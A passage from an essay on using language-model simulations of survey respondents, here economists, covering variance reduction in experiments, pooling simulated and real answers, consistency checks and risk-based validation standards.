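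The same idea works for experiments. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) analyze randomized trials in which the model predicts everyone's answer but researchers observe only some people's. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a new study of rent control changes economists' minds. It sends the study to a random half of them and later surveys some economists in each half. Support for rent control differs by 12 points between those sent the study and the rest. If predictions made beforehand already differed by 5 points in the same direction by chance, a full adjustment lowers the estimated effect to 7 points. Van Loon and Kanopka derive estimators that stay unbiased even in small samples, including some that tune the adjustment separately for each group. They also provide software for dividing a budget between real answers and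 predictions.

Predictions help less when the ministry already has better information. In one application in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026), a technology platform's data on users from before the experiment accounted for nearly all the reduction in variance, and the model's predictions added little. Predictions might also add little for a ministry that knew how each economist had answered the same question last year.

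### What a simulated respondent is worth

Bang and colleagues measure a simulation's accuracy by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate, which makes it easier to judge whether the simulation is good enough. When support is near 60 percent, a simulation with a typical error of 10 points is about as accurate as a random sample of 24 economists. Suppose the official accepts a 5 percent chance of being on the wrong side of a 60 percent threshold, and errors follow a bell curve. A simulation that estimates 90 percent support would then need to match a sample of only 7 economists, while one that estimates 66 percent would need to match about 180. The small open models that Bang and colleagues tested on public opinion matched samples of 6 to 8 people on older surveys, and the best model matched a sample of 49 on new polls.

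A user can also pool a simulation with a real survey, by treating it as that many extra respondents:

pooled support = (real respondents × real support + worth × simulated support) ÷ (real respondents + worth)

If 60 percent of 25 surveyed economists support a policy, and a simulation as informative as a survey of 23 economists puts support at 72 percent, the pooled estimate is 66 percent. This estimate is as accurate as a survey of 48 economists, provided the 25 are a random sample. The figure of 23 needn't be exact, because pooling is more accurate than the survey alone as long as the simulation is really as informative as a survey of at least 12.

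The official now has four estimates from the same data: 72 percent from the simulation, 66 from pooling, 60 from the survey and 56 from the correction. To judge the simulation, pooling uses only its record on other questions, while the correction uses only how it did on these 25 people. If the simulation matches individuals as well as simulation A does, the 16-point gap between its predictions for the 25 and their answers is good evidence that it overstates support on this question. With simulation B, much of the gap could be chance, and pooling makes more sense. But pooling requires measuring the simulation's worth on economists, and Bang and colleagues tested only the general public.

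They also found that adding more simulations helps little. If the sixteen models' errors had been unrelated, together they would have been worth 207 people on older surveys. Because the models shared most of their errors, they were worth only 25, compared with 23 for the best single model.

Putting real answers to other questions in the prompt helped much more than adding other models. On weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 people on its own. Adding twelve other models raised this to 33, while including the real results of three other questions from the same survey raised it to 38.5, and including half the survey's results raised it to 50.5. On a subset of these questions, recent results from other pollsters raised Fable's worth only from 30 to 31, while half of the same survey raised it to 54. The gains were largest for questions that closely resembled others in the prompt,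 such as ratings of different politicians.

For economists, this suggests having a real panel answer a few related questions and simulating the rest. Even simple arithmetic can use the real answers:

estimate for the new question = real result for the old question + (simulated result for the new one − simulated result for the old one)

Past survey results can help correct a model's predictions. Suppose 40 percent of real economists supported last year's tariff, but the model estimated 50 percent, and it predicts 62 percent for this year's. Subtracting the 10-point error from the new prediction gives 52 percent. This helps if the model makes similar errors on both questions. When the errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of 0.8, the correction divides the expected squared error by 2.5. If the correlation is below 0.5, the correction makes the estimate worse.

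Asking people the actual question is still better when possible. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people every question and pooling their answers with Fable's was as accurate as surveying 81 people. Asking 100 people half of the questions and simulating the other half was as accurate as surveying 72. Simulation may be unnecessary if somebody has recently asked the same question, since a poll from a median of 12 days earlier was as accurate as surveying 286 people.

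Huang and colleagues earlier measured how many simulated answers a user can collect before the margin of error becomes misleadingly small. They take past questions with known results and compute a confidence interval for each from the first simulated answer, then the first two, and so on. The measure is the largest number of answers for which the intervals contain the real result often enough at that number and every smaller one. For 95 percent confidence, they allow at most 2.5 percent of the intervals to miss. This is half the usual 5 percent because the real results also come from samples.

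This standard is stricter. Bang and colleagues calculate that a version of it typically gives a little over half of their own figure, so a model worth 23 people by their measure would be worth about 13. The standard is also hard to apply to economists, because it allows only one miss in 40 past questions and none in the 31 that the Clark Center usually asks in six months.

### Proposed standards for a simulated Keynesian

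An official who wants to simulate Keynesians has no record of past simulation errors, because pollsters seldom note which economists are Keynesians. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes checks that need few or no human answers.

One test checks a simulation for logical consistency. If 70 percent of simulated Keynesians and 40 percent of other simulated economists favor a stimulus, the simulated figure for all economists has to be between 40 and 70 percent. A stricter version requires the share of Keynesians among economists to be the same on every question. If the figure for all economists is 55 percent, half of them must be Keynesians. But if the simulation also finds that a tax cut is favored by 60 percent of Keynesians, 20 percent of other economists and 30 percent of all economists, only a quarter of economists can be Keynesians,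 so the two sets of answers are inconsistent.

Another check is whether the simulation matches what informed people expect. For example, simulated Keynesians and monetarists should agree on facts, such as how a country measures unemployment, but disagree about whether the money supply should grow at a fixed rate.

Neumann and colleagues had nine models rate how harmful various claims would be to certain groups, answering as men, as women and as an average person. No model passed every check. The researchers tested consistency on four divisive topics, using 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. The average person's rating fell between the men's and the women's for at least 80 percent of the claims in only 12 combinations, and only 19 combinations were compatible with a fixed mix of men and women. Versions of GPT-3.5 gave different ratings for men and women even on claims such as "a circle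 is round", while most newer models understated real differences on divisive topics. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims made it meet expectations on every topic tested but lowered its score on the easier consistency check from 44 to 19 percent.

These checks take little effort and are worth running first, but they can wrongly fail a model or wrongly pass one. If a model gives nearly the same rating for men and women, a little random variation can push the average person's rating outside the narrow gap between them. A caricature could pass the comparison with expectations, because the version that uses no human data checks only whether the groups differ, not whether they differ by the right amount.

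Hullman and colleagues accept uncorrected simulations for exploration, such as finding questions that might divide Keynesians from other economists. But they say a researcher who uses simulated answers as evidence about real people should correct them with real answers. Using them uncorrected would require that leakage hasn't distorted the test of the model and that the model's errors don't affect the quantity of interest. Suppose the simulation overstates support for a stimulus by 5 points among Keynesians and understates it by 5 among an equal number of monetarists. Overall support is right, but the gap between the schools is 10 points too wide. Hullman and colleagues cite a calculation in which a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly, yet an estimate based on its labels was off by roughly 30 percent.

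Reproducing known effects isn't enough for policy advice. In a test on 156 published experiments, cited by Hullman and colleagues, language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of cases where people had shown none. A simulated Keynesian should therefore have to match real Keynesians both on questions where their school affects their answers and on questions where it doesn't.

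Correcting the model's errors is difficult in practice because it requires a random sample of real Keynesians. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who have collected enough real answers to measure those errors may not need the model's answers.

Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, set requirements by use instead of by measured error. These are the rules for political parties mentioned earlier, and they adapt easily to economists. Only a discussion among real Keynesians could show how they reason with one another about something new. For comparing options, the requirements rise with the risk:

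| Risk | Minimum for a simulated Keynesian |
|---|---|
| Private brainstorming | The label "Keynesian" alone, or with real data |
| A limited, reversible choice | Real Keynesians' past answers or writings, ideally with a quick check by some of them |
| A costly or far-reaching choice | A check by real Keynesians, and separate evidence from real people before acting |

Under Novelli and colleagues' rules, an official could use a label to narrow five stimulus plans down to two, but not to choose the plan that goes to parliament. The rules are reasonable up to a point, but they treat more data as if it guaranteed more accuracy. The digital twins built from 500 of a person's answers were hardly more accurate than those built from 14 demographic traits. Both would count as well grounded under the rules, so an official who followed them should still measure the errors.

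*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) warns that matching survey answers doesn't prove a simulation can predict behavior. A Keynesian might support stimulus in a poll but, as an adviser, oppose a particular stimulus bill. Anyone who claims to predict her advice has to test the simulation against advice economists have given. The companion paper, *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), turns this into a set of tests and runs them on nine models and twenty sources of human data, with simple statistical populations for comparison. The company Artificial Societies helped run the research and sells simulated audiences, so a buyer should want someone else to repeat the tests.

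### Matching the test to the use

The table combines these proposals into a minimum test for each use of simulated economists.

| Use | Test | Real answers needed | Good enough when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing arguments | Someone who knows the subject checks each argument | None | The arguments are sound |
| Estimating the balance of opinion | Compare simulated and real percentages on similar recent questions | Past polls, or a random sample of answers to the new question | An error of a plausible size wouldn't change the decision |
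| Predicting one expert | Compare with the expert's own new answers, and with guesses based on their school | Several dozen answers from that expert | It beats those guesses, including where the expert departs from the school |
| Replacing a panel | Compare decisions based on the simulation with decisions based on a real panel, on questions chosen at random | A real panel that keeps answering some of the questions | Wrong decisions are rare, and not concentrated where they cost most |

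A simulation of one expert should be compared with simple guesses because, as in the example of Anna Reed, it can match the expert less often than giving the same answer to every question would. A test with only a few questions is also imprecise. If a simulation matches an expert on 20 of 25 new questions, its 80% match rate has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

An official who wants to replace a panel with a simulation needs to know how often the simulation would lead to a different decision. To be 95 percent confident that this happens less than 5 percent of the time, the official would need to test 59 randomly chosen questions and reach the same decision as with the panel on every one. The Clark Center takes almost a year to ask that many questions. Passing this test would not resolve the objections about legitimacy and accountability.
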